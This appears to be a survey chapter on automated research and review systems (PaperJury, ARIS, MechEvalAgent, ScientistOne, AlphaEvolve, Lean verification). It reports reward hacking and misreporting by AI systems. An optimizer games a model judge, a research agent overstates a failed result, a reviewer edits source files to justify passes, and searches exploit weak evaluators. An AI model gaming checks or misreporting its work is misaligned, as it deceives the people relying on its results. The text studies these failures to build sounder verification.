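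Mechanical checks use almost no compute. In the one run with full accounting, the models that proposed and judged the change used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test suite used about 45 million. Wahi does not compare the gated system with an ungated one, so readers can tell from the log what the gates stopped but not how much they improved the final instructions. All the models also came from one family.

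### Complaints from models, verdicts from code

Wahi's loop can test its changes on cases with known answers. A manuscript has no such pass rate. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *PaperJury*, apply fixed rules to model reviews instead. Their system looks for weaknesses in computer-science papers written by people and repairs some of them before submission. One round works like this:

1. Code divides the LaTeX source into labeled passages, and the system records the paper's central claims. Later edits may not change these claims.
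2. Three model reviewers read the whole paper and list its weaknesses, pointing to the passages that support each complaint.
3. Code merges duplicate complaints and sorts the rest. Minor ones take a cheaper route. Major complaints that are open to dispute go to a trial.
4. In the trial, one model defends the paper using the full text. A jury of other models examines the passages in question.
5. Code counts the votes. If enough jurors have voted and enough agree, it drops the complaint as invalid, sends it for repair, or defers it to the author.
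6. A model drafts each repair, and a series of guard checks decides whether the edit goes into the paper.

The edited paper then gets fresh reviews. The loop ends when a query of the complaint records shows that a fixed stopping condition has been met, or after five rounds.

The option to defer matters because editing can't resolve every valid complaint. If a paper needs another experiment, a model that must "fix" the text can only soften the claim or invent a result, as the rewriting model did in Baumann and colleagues' study.

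The guards check that an edit stays within its assigned passage, leaves cross-references intact and doesn't stop the paper from compiling. Code also rates each edit's risk, and risky edits get a closer check for changes of meaning. That check needs a model, so the guards are not purely mechanical. The system records all edits so that it can undo any of them.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on twelve papers, four each from computer vision, language processing and machine learning. Experts listed the major problems in each paper and later audited samples of the output. Precision is the share of a system's major complaints that matched the experts' list, and recall is the share of the problems on that list that the system found.

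| System | Precision | Recall | Unsafe edits | Hours per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite, no review | – | – | 61 of 254 (24.0%) | 0.31 |
| Model critic only | 43.7% | 46.2% | – | 0.51 |
| Loop run by a model judge | 51.2% | 53.3% | 19 of 172 (11.0%) | 2.06 |
| Exhaustive critic | 34.1% | 72.1% | – | 8.37 |
| PaperJury | 68.4% | 63.7% | 4 of 161 (2.5%) | 2.47 |

The difference in unsafe edits between PaperJury and the model-judge loop is probably not due to chance, although edits to the same paper are not fully independent. The expert list was also incomplete. Experts judged 84.7% of a sample of 98 PaperJury complaints valid, and the sample included some complaints not on the list.

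The experts agreed with the system's three-way verdict in 88.7% of audited cases, compared with 68.1% for the model-judge loop. Dropping a valid complaint is the more worrying error, because it leaves a known problem in the paper. Excluding cases they couldn't decide, the experts disagreed with 5 of the 39 decisions to drop a complaint.

Removing one component at a time on six of the papers gives a better idea of what the rules contribute:

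| Version | Agreement with expert verdicts | Unsafe edits |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.1% | 2.9% |
| Without fixed routing of complaints | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Without the trial | 72.8% | 5.2% |
| Without the protected claims | 85.7% | 11.2% |
| Without the guard checks | 85.9% | 18.1% |

The guards blocked 33 of 194 proposed edits in the main test. If 18.1% of the 194 were unsafe, as in the version without guards, about 35 were unsafe. Four of those got through, so about 31 of the 33 blocked edits would have been unsafe and only about two sound. This estimate is rough because the 18.1% comes from a different run on half of the papers, but it suggests that the guards were not blocking edits at random.

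Like The AI Scientist's reviewer, PaperJury doesn't rerun experiments, so it couldn't detect an invented table if the numbers were consistent. Deferring to the author also assumes that the author is a person who will deal with the complaint. In an automated research loop, the complaint would go back to the generator unless the designers sent it to a person.

### Whether the verdict is still a model's opinion

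One objection to PaperJury is that its code only counts votes, which models cast after reading the paper. I think this is mostly right about the verdicts. Like any panel, a jury improves on a single judge only if its members make different mistakes, even when code counts their votes.

A fixed pass mark has the same limitation. Jiang and colleagues applied one to their reviewers' average score, and many fabricated papers still passed.

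The component tests fit this view. Replacing the trial with a single model's judgment lowered agreement with the experts by 15 points, but it removed the defense and the jury as well as the vote count. The trial may have helped because more models assessed each complaint and received different evidence. To isolate the effect of counting in code, Wang and colleagues would have to give a model the same jury votes and let it choose the verdict.

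Wahi's system also has this problem, although its final condition is a measured pass rate, because in some suites a model judge decides whether each answer passes. One optimizer learned to begin every explanation with vocabulary that the judge favored, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no improvement in finding defects. That change easily satisfies R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S). Held-out cases would probably not expose it either, because the same judge would score them.

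The objection has less force against rules that limit what happens after a verdict. If PaperJury's jury wrongly upholds a complaint, the guards still confine the resulting edit to one passage and require the paper to compile. Removing the guards raised the share of unsafe edits sixfold but barely changed agreement on verdicts. A fixed stopping rule also prevents the model that wrote the edits from declaring the paper finished.

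A rule in code is also easier to audit, because the same votes always give the same verdict. But the number going into a gate needs as much scrutiny as the rule, because a review score, unlike a file hash, depends on the reviewer's reading of the paper.

### ARIS and what the reviewer gets to see

*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an open-source system from Shanghai in which one model, the executor, writes the paper and runs experiments. A second model, preferably from another company, scores the work out of ten and lists what to fix. The review loop ends once the score passes a threshold, 6 by default, and the executor has resolved every critical problem. It also ends after four rounds, even if the paper hasn't met those conditions. According to ARIS's project page, the executor skips any requested experiment that needs more than four GPU-hours and flags it for a human.

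These rules are in plain-text files that a coding agent reads and carries out. They are closer to ZTARE's evidence rule than to a hard gate, because the agent can misread or ignore an instruction.

The instruction file reproduced in OpenSkillIndex's *Auto-claude-code-research-in-sleep auto-review-loop* offers three levels of difficulty, with Claude as the executor and GPT as the reviewer:

| Setting | What the reviewer gets |
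|---|---|
| Medium (default) | Material that Claude selects |
| Hard | The same, plus a memory of its earlier suspicions. Claude may dispute a criticism, and GPT rules on it |
| Nightmare | All of the above, plus direct access to the repository, where GPT checks whether the code matches the claims |

Yang, Li and Li require the executor to give the reviewer file paths rather than a summary, because a summary would pass on the executor's view of the work. The executor can still distort the review by choosing which files to send. If it sends the log of one successful run and omits nine failures, every sentence in the paper may match the evidence that the reviewer sees. A reviewer with access to the whole repository could find the other nine if their logs still exist.

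The system also has separate audits for the evaluation code, the match between results and claims, and the numbers in the manuscript. The code audit looks for problems such as reference answers that a model made up or scores divided by a figure from the model's own predictions. A failed audit doesn't stop the workflow, but the instructions forbid marking an affected claim as fully supported until the executor resolves the problem. This keeps a false alarm from halting sound work, but it also lets the loop continue when the problem is real.

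There is little evidence on how well this works. Yang, Li and Li document one overnight run of about eight hours in which the reviewer's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 over four rounds. The system ran more than 20 experiments and removed claims that the evidence didn't support. They caution against generalizing from a single paper. The score also came from the reviewer that the executor was trying to satisfy. They have proposed but not yet run a controlled comparison of reviewer pairings, and they report no test of the three settings. The closest evidence on access is Luo and colleagues' experiment, in which an auditor did much better with the records of the work than with the manuscript alone.

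The choice of a reviewer from another company is also less obviously safe than it sounds. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) measured what happened to success rates on coding tasks when one model reviewed another's work:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by the same model | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |

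Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's code a lot, but Claude's own code got worse after GPT-5.5 reviewed it. GPT-5.5 also got most of its gain when it reviewed its own code, so the benefit did not depend mainly on using a different company's model. ARIS normally has a GPT model review a Claude model's work, which is the pairing that made the code worse. That loss may not carry over to ARIS, which uses different versions of the models and reviews papers as well as code. For code, at least, a loop could guard against it by running the tests before and after each revision and restoring the earlier version if fewer passed.

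## MechEvalAgent: reviewing research by running its code

MechEvalAgent, developed mainly at the University of Chicago, reruns the code as a routine part of each review. ARIS lets its reviewer open the repository only at the hardest setting, and PaperJury never reruns an experiment. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) presented MechEvalAgent in *The Story is Not the Science* at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They tested it on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior. Claims in this field usually name specific parts, so a program can test them by switching those parts off or trying them on new inputs.

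### What the system receives and checks

Each study has to arrive in a standard form:

- a plan with the goal, the hypothesis and the intended method
- a report with the results and conclusions
- the code and data
- a walkthrough that explains the code.

Human researchers rarely publish a plan, so for their work the team extracted the goals, claims and methods from the paper.

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and works in notebooks that record every program's output and errors. Several agents then fill in a pass-or-fail checklist. These are some of the items:

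| Dimension | What the agents check |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, and the report gives error bars or significance tests |
| Reproducibility | Whether the code runs and does the right calculation, and whether a fresh attempt gets within 5% of the reported numbers |
| Generalizability | Whether the finding holds on another model and on new data |

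For the fresh attempt, a new session of the same model gets the plan and the code but not the report, so it can't copy the reported numbers. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results.

The generalizability items are fairly easy to pass. The agent has up to three tries to find a suitable model or dataset, and one successful example is enough. Some checks only tested whether a network's early layers had a similar function in another model, which the human judges considered too shallow.

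### A correlation from 20 examples

In one study, an AI research agent had to explain how a language model predicts acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". The agent looked for a circuit, a small set of components that reproduces the behavior. It evaluated the circuit by calculating a correlation from the model's output scores, which it reported as 0.66.

MechEvalAgent's fresh session found a largely overlapping circuit but got a correlation of 0.72, about 9% higher and outside the 5% tolerance. The discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs. Bai and colleagues traced it to one line of the original code:

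`for ex in examples[:20]:`

The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The fresh session followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. Someone reading the report would have seen a plausible number and no sign of the smaller sample. The human judge also had the code but reported no problem.

This doesn't show that the circuit was wrong. If the metric is an ordinary correlation across examples, 20 examples give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85 around 0.66, which easily includes 0.72. The replication's result was also slightly better for the circuit than the original. But readers weren't given the sample size, so they couldn't tell how imprecise the number was. A careful reader of the code could have spotted the `[:20]` without running anything, but the rerun showed there was something to look for.

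### Running, matching and supporting

A study can fail in three separate ways, and MechEvalAgent found examples of each:

| Question | Study | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run? | A human-written repository on how models track characters' beliefs | One notebook was an invalid file that would not open |
| Does it give the reported numbers? | The acronym study | 0.72 instead of 0.66 |
| Do the numbers support the claim? | An AI agent's replication of a study on indirect objects | The agent claimed strong support for its hypothesis after a failed test |

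The last study used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A circuit that explains this should keep most of the full model's preference for the right name. The agent's circuit kept −4.2% of it, so it slightly favored the wrong name. The agent still wrote that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating the published conclusion from its training data.

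Rerunning that code would presumably give −4.2% again, so execution alone would not expose the problem. MechEvalAgent found it by comparing the conclusion with the recorded result. Its coherence checks don't run any code, so a model still largely judges by reading whether the numbers support the claim. MechEvalAgent has an advantage over a manuscript reviewer because it reads the original output as well as the author's account.

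It caught a similar contradiction in a study of how models recognize unanswerable questions. Removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

### Agreement with the human judges

Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 studies. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half by replicating published findings and half by exploring open questions. The other ten were repositories by human researchers.

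The judges were three of the paper's own authors. Each study had one judge, who used the same checklist and instructions as MechEvalAgent and also reran the code. Judging a study took them 2.2 hours on average. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour for an AI-generated study and about an hour for a human-written one.

MechEvalAgent and the judge agreed on 86.4% of checklist verdicts for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. For these figures, the team ran MechEvalAgent three times and counted an item as a pass only if it passed every time. With a majority vote over the three runs, agreement rose to 89.4%.

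MechEvalAgent passed about 76% of items, so some of this agreement would occur by chance. If a human judge independently passed the same share, the two would agree 64% of the time. The measured 80% is clearly better than that, but less impressive than it sounds. Each study also had only one judge, so there is no way to tell how often two humans would have agreed.

More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. A study can easily fail one item, because the checklist is long and a single bad run counts as a failure. None of the 20 AI-generated studies passed the item on statistical significance, compared with six of the ten human-written ones.

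### Were the 51 additional issues real?

The judges found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported another 51 that the judges had not found, but nobody outside the team checked the additional reports.

The closest thing to a confirmation is a rating exercise in which the judges read the system's assessments from one run and rated whether the issues were correct, meaningful and complete. The ratings averaged above 4.7 out of 5 on every dimension, so the judges seem to have accepted most of the system's reasoning once they saw it. But their own team had built the system, and they didn't report a verdict on each of the 51.

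Bai and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and they had no set of studies known to be sound on which to measure one. Their counts only set limits:

| Assumption | MechEvalAgent | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 51 are real | Found 118 of 138 problems (86%) | Found 87 of 138 (63%) |
| All 51 are false alarms | 51 of its 118 complaints were wrong (43%) | Found all 87 problems |

Some of the 51 issues may be real but unimportant. On the item about redundant code, the system and the judges agreed on only 30 to 40% of the 30 studies, so they disagreed on about 18 to 21. The system tended to object when an AI agent copied a block of code instead of writing a reusable function, and the judges did not. If these disagreements are included in the 51, they make up more than a third of the total, and they don't affect whether a finding is true. The paper's appendix also gives averages per study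 that add up to about 137 unique issues, and Bai and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The judges found 20 problems that the system missed. For example, in a study of how models process instructions in several languages, the report gave a neuron a support value of +0.13, but that figure came from a single translation task, not from the average over the whole task.

Access to the code also prevented a false rejection. One judge criticized a research agent for switching to a different model without justification. The code showed that the agent switched only after the first model had failed to load.

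### Reviewing without execution, and the risk of gaming

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of the reviewer, one that could read only the report and one that could read the whole repository but not run it. These versions' agreement with the judges fell to about 45% on average, mostly because they marked too many items as failed.

Part of that drop follows from the design, because the checklist includes whether code runs and whether a replication succeeds, and a reviewer that can't run anything has to guess at both. The comparison is good evidence that reading is a poor way to answer questions about execution. It is much weaker evidence about how many unsupported conclusions a reader would accept, since the restricted versions erred towards rejection. BadScientist's reviewers, by contrast, often accepted papers with no experiments behind them.

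Nobody tried to game MechEvalAgent; the research agents got no feedback from it and were not told to deceive it. But in early runs, the reviewer itself sometimes edited a study's source files to justify a pass, though its instructions forbade this. The team restricted the reviewer's file access and used version control to detect changes. The reviewer still occasionally alters code that it should copy exactly, and it tends to resolve ambiguities in the checklist in the study's favor.

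A research loop that used this reviewer for its score could learn to exploit that leniency. It could also exploit the plan, because the generator writes the plan and the fresh session follows it. If the plan for the acronym study had specified the first 20 examples, the replication would probably have matched the report. Someone would then have had to judge whether 20 examples were enough.

### Faulty code that reproduces its results

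Published research offers a larger test of the difference between matching a number and supporting a claim. The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who recheck published studies, audited 110 economics and political science articles and found coding errors in 26 (Brodeur 2026, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*). In response, a World Bank team released a public code-review tool for AI agents. According to Torres, it runs more than 60 read-only checks and ranks the problems it finds by severity.

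Independent researchers got the published results from the original data and code for the 85% of articles that counted as computationally reproducible. They fixed broken file paths and installed missing software packages without counting these problems as failures. The coding errors affected the calculations themselves. Some datasets contained many duplicate observations, some programs mislabeled who had received a treatment, and some used a different statistical method from the article's.

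Suppose a dataset accidentally contains every observation twice. The estimated effect stays the same, but the standard error shrinks by a factor of √2 because the program counts the copies as independent observations. A test statistic of 1.5 becomes 2.12, which is above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Rerunning the code on the same data gives 2.12 again, so reproducing the result does not reveal the error.

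Not every error changed an article's conclusions. To see how much the results depended on particular choices, the teams also tried reasonable alternatives on the same data. Of the originally significant estimates, 72% stayed significant in the same direction. When the teams changed how they measured the outcome, only 45% did. Still, every significant result disappeared in only three studies.

These figures probably overstate the reliability of the published literature as a whole, because all the articles came from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Only about 30% of the articles included the raw data and the code for cleaning it, so errors at that stage often went undetected. Teams with more coding experience also found lower robustness, which suggests that less experienced teams missed problems.

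The teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article, while MechEvalAgent's judges spent 2.2 hours per study. The fields and tasks differ, but an expert with more time could probably have found more failures than the 87 the judges found.

### ScientistOne: recording the evidence during the work

MechEvalAgent reviews finished studies. ScientistOne, a research system from Google Cloud, tries to keep unsupported claims out of the paper in the first place. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, require every claim to have a recorded source. The system works in five steps:

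1. It retrieves papers from a scholarly database and builds its bibliography from them.
2. It tries many solutions to the research problem, and a fixed evaluator scores each one.
3. A model writes an outline and tags each factual claim with its source, such as a line in the experiment log.
4. Ordinary code confirms that the sources exist and that the reported score is the best run's score. A model looks for exaggerated claims and unfair comparisons, and the system revises the outline.
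5. After the system has written the full paper, a verifier checks each claim against its source again. A model then corrects or removes the sentences that fail.

A draft becomes the final paper only when no blocking violations remain. This works like a hard gate for numbers, but a model still judges whether a cited abstract supports a sentence. A later system, *EviGraph* (2026), takes a similar approach with a graph of evidence that it inspects and repairs during the research.

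Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computer-systems problems, for a total of 75 papers. The score check excludes one problem because its scores depended on the hardware, so it covers 12 papers per system.

| System | Reported score reproduced | Invented references | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
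| The AI Scientist, template-free version | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

DeepScientist's scores nearly always reproduced, but only a third of its papers described the method the code used. A reproducible score is therefore weak evidence that the paper correctly explains how the score was produced.

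The AI Scientist had a different problem. In one case, its chosen solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from a real run of a different version that the system had tested as an ablation. A gate that only checked whether 25.39 appeared in the logs would have accepted this number. The AI Scientist's poor result on method descriptions is less informative, because Meng and colleagues attribute much of it to a mismatch between its design and these tasks.

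For ScientistOne, they also checked 639 numerical claims against the log lines the writer had cited. All but 12 matched, and most of the 12 were parsing mistakes, such as treating the 80 in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. But the check allows a 5% relative difference, so a reported accuracy of 84% would match a logged 81%. It also can't test descriptions such as "near-optimal". One ScientistOne paper described "LLM-guided evolutionary search" although the submitted code never called a language model, and the verifier passed it.

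An automated reviewer that read the manuscripts accepted six of ScientistOne's 15 papers and at most two from any other system. This is some evidence that reviewing papers by reading them works, since ScientistOne's papers were also the best supported. But the reviewer was not very consistent, and gave ScientistOne's three papers on one problem scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10.

The same team designed ScientistOne and the audit, and adapted the competing systems to the tasks. Twelve successes out of 12 are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, by the same calculation as for ZTARE's counter-tests. Human reviewers confirmed the flagged scores, references and rule violations, but this check could not reveal unflagged problems. The audit missed at least one, a DeepScientist program that exploited the evaluator by rearranging values within a table. Only two of the five model judges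 objected, so it passed by majority vote.

In the paper, Meng and colleagues also make an unsupported claim of their own, that all the systems match or exceed human experts on all five tasks. On the task of reducing the cost of moving data between clouds, they report a cost of 626 for the experts and 627, 690 and 734 for three of the systems. Rerunning every program could confirm these numbers without exposing the mistake, which is in the sentence summarizing them.

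## AlphaEvolve and machine-checked proofs: results a program can verify

In some parts of mathematics, a program can check the claim itself, not just a number that supports it. If someone claims a formula multiplies any two matrices correctly, a program can expand the formula and compare it with the definition of a matrix product. The result doesn't depend on who found the formula or how well they describe it.

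### How AlphaEvolve searches

Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in a 2025 white paper. It is a research loop in which language models edit programs and ordinary code scores them. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies it to encryption software, the user supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. One round goes like this:

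1. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs from its database.
2. A language model reads them, along with the user's advice, and writes modified versions.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and returns a score.
4. The valid programs with the highest scores enter the database and serve as starting points for later attempts.

AlphaEvolve grew out of an earlier system, FunSearch, which found new solutions to the cap set problem (how many points a grid can hold with no three in a line). Both search for programs instead of searching directly for a mathematical object, but AlphaEvolve works on a larger scale:

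| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model edits | One Python function, up to 20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time for one evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Model outputs needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

In most of the mathematical work, each program searches for a mathematical object. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. The programs are often hard to interpret, but nobody has to understand them to check the object.

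### Checking Strassen's method

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Let the first matrix have rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second have rows (e, f) and (g, h). By definition, their product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh). Strassen's method calculates seven products:

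- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
- m₄ = d(g − e)
- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

It then adds and subtracts them to get the four entries. Expanding the brackets shows whether each entry is right:

| Entry | Strassen's formula | Expanded | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ | (ae + ah + de + dh) + (dg − de) − (ah + bh) + (bg + bh − dg − dh) | ae + bg |
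| Top right | m₃ + m₅ | (af − ah) + (ah + bh) | af + bh |
| Bottom left | m₂ + m₄ | (ce + de) + (dg − de) | ce + dg |
| Bottom right | m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ | (ae + ah + de + dh) − (ce + de) + (af − ah) + (ce + cf − ae − af) | cf + dh |

All four match the definition, so the method works for every pair of 2×2 matrices. It also works when the letters stand for smaller matrices, where the order of multiplication matters, because entries of the first matrix always stay on the left. People can therefore use it to multiply large matrices block by block.

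Trying a few numbers would be a weaker test. If f equals h, then m₃ is zero, and a faulty formula that left out m₃ would still give the right answer. Comparing coefficients avoids this problem. There are 16 ways to multiply an entry of the first matrix by an entry of the second, and each of the four results needs the right coefficient for all 16, so a program has 64 numbers to compare.

### The 4×4 result

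Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. The AlphaEvolve white paper reports a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

The check is the same but longer. There are 16 × 16 = 256 possible products and 16 results, so a program compares 4,096 coefficients. It must use exact numbers. A search that works with decimals might produce a coefficient of 0.4999997, which it must round to ½ before the check can show that the method is exact.

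If the checking program is correct, a result that matches all 4,096 coefficients is valid no matter how many attempts came before it. A long search can produce a false pass when the loop relies instead on a noisy measurement or a model's opinion.

The check doesn't show that 48 is the minimum, that the method is new or that it is faster in practice. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, using the method at all five levels of recursion takes about 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million, or 10% fewer. Extra additions and memory use could cancel out that saving. Only a timed run can show whether the method is faster, and a loop can game speed measurements.

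Ding and colleagues count FunSearch and AlphaEvolve among the clearest successes of the language-model era because each automatically checks what its generator produces. They also include AlphaTensor, an earlier system that searched for ways to multiply matrices and accepted only algebraically valid ones.

### Results on 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) tests AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The paper also reports the problems where it fell short, including some the team tried only briefly.

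One of the problems shows why an example can count as a result. It concerns functions f that are never negative and are zero outside the interval from −¼ to ¼. As a mirrored copy of f slides across the original, their largest overlap is the highest value of ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx over all shifts t. The problem is to find the largest constant C such that this overlap is always at least C times the square of the area under f.

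The ratio for any single function is an upper limit on C. A flat function has a ratio of 2. The function 1/√(2x + ½) has a lower ratio of π/2, or about 1.571. Before the AlphaEvolve work, the lowest known ratio was 1.50992. AlphaEvolve beat this most cheaply by running a small model many times, which cost a few dollars.

Raising the lower limit, which stood at 1.28, takes an argument about every possible function, so no example can do it. In many of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve could therefore work on only one of the two limits. Georgiev and colleagues think it is good at finding constructions that were already within reach but would have taken people too long to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new idea.

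### Searches that exploited weak evaluators

The same team saw what it calls a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the set-up instead of real solutions. Some loopholes came from an evaluator that checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere, and others came from the unreliable answers of cheap language models.

As an example of the first kind of loophole, suppose a function must never be negative and the evaluator checks it only at the multiples of 0.01. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it is zero at all of those points, but it is −1 halfway between them. If breaking the rule improves the score, a long search will tend to find functions like this one.

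A finer grid doesn't solve the problem, because a faster wave can still go negative between the new points. A better fix is to allow only functions that are straight lines between neighboring grid points. Such a function can be negative only if it is negative at a grid point, so checking the grid points is enough. Code can also calculate a guaranteed lower bound for the function on each interval instead of sampling it.

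Georgiev and colleagues also changed how the evaluator scored programs. When they wanted a construction that worked for all prime numbers, they averaged each program's score over many large primes, so a trick that suited one prime gained little. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on distances worked better than a count of touching pairs. The distance score measures progress toward a solution, but two cylinders a billionth of a unit apart do not touch, so a search guided by such a score also needs an exact test for the final answer.

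Georgiev and colleagues took up to a few hours on average to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months discovering the hidden constraints that would lead the system to valid solutions. The problems were different, and Georgiev and colleagues mostly started from precise statements in the mathematical literature. Scientists who start with a vaguer goal have to define what counts as a valid solution, and the evaluator can only be as good as that definition.

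### From many cases to all cases

No number of tests can prove a claim that covers infinitely many cases. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 41 × 41, which is not prime.

Georgiev and colleagues met this difficulty with Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In the version they studied, space is a finite grid of p × p × p points, where p is a prime, and lines that leave one side come back on the other. The aim is to find the smallest such set. AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its size is

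¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛

For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points, and counting the points in the construction also gives 53. The formula slightly refines the best earlier bound, which had the same two leading terms.

To cover all such primes, the team gave the construction to Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, which wrote a proof and derived the formula. The team compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. A third system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

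That worked in three dimensions. In four, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula for the size that the team could compare with counts, so people checked the proof by hand. The five-dimensional proof needed a human check too. AlphaProof could handle only fairly simple proofs that relied entirely on results already in Lean's mathematics library.

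### What Lean guarantees

A Lean file contains a formal statement and a proof of it. Lean's kernel, a small part of the software, accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. This makes Lean a hard gate, because polished wording can't make it accept a faulty step. A research loop that accepts only formal proofs may still reject a sound argument, because the argument might use mathematics that nobody has yet added to Lean's library.

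The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Someone still has to decide whether that statement means what the paper claims. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose a paper announces a counterexample and supplies this Lean proof:

`theorem counterexample : ∃ a b c n : ℕ, n > 2 ∧ a^n + b^n = c^n := ⟨0, 0, 0, 3, by norm_num⟩`

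The proof is valid because ℕ, the set of whole numbers, includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The author forgot to require positive numbers, so the formal statement has no bearing on Fermat's theorem. A reader would spot this mistake at once, but the statement in a research paper may depend on dozens of definitions, and one missing condition in any of them can have the same effect.

A proof can also rest on an added axiom that assumes the difficult part. ZTARE's documentation warns of a similar problem, in which a program runs correctly but assumes its conclusion. An unfinished proof can contain the word `sorry`, which marks a missing step and lets the file compile with a warning. Added axioms and `sorry` are easier to catch, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one behind `sorry`.

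A generator in a research loop that writes both the formal statement and the proof can therefore make progress by weakening the statement, as ZTARE did when it rewrote its own rubric. It is safer for a person to write the statement first and store it where the generator can't change it. A script can then confirm that the statement is unchanged, compile the proof and list its axioms. The person has to understand a page or so of definitions but not the whole proof.

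### A Lean proof that differed from the paper

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down even when the flow starts out smooth. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, OpenAI's agents worked for about 88 hours, and formalizing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved and that the proof needs examination.

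A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then compared the Lean code with the paper and found that the two do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, so the problem is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

In the Fermat example, the formal statement was wrong. Here it seems to be right, but Lean has not checked the argument that the paper gives. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the result is true can rely on the formal proof, provided the statement is correct, but one who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't rely on that step in the same way.

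### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The manuscripts claim proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians have not confirmed the claims.

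OpenAI had released a more selective set of results in August. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes the release as a 249-page document with ten results, each with a formal proof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said it had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness.

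In October, most of the results had no Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results had one. If each manuscript has one main result, roughly 300 manuscripts had a formal proof and 420 did not. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about 50% were published without full verification. The two figures may refer to different dates or definitions, and OpenAI has said it will keep adding formal proofs.

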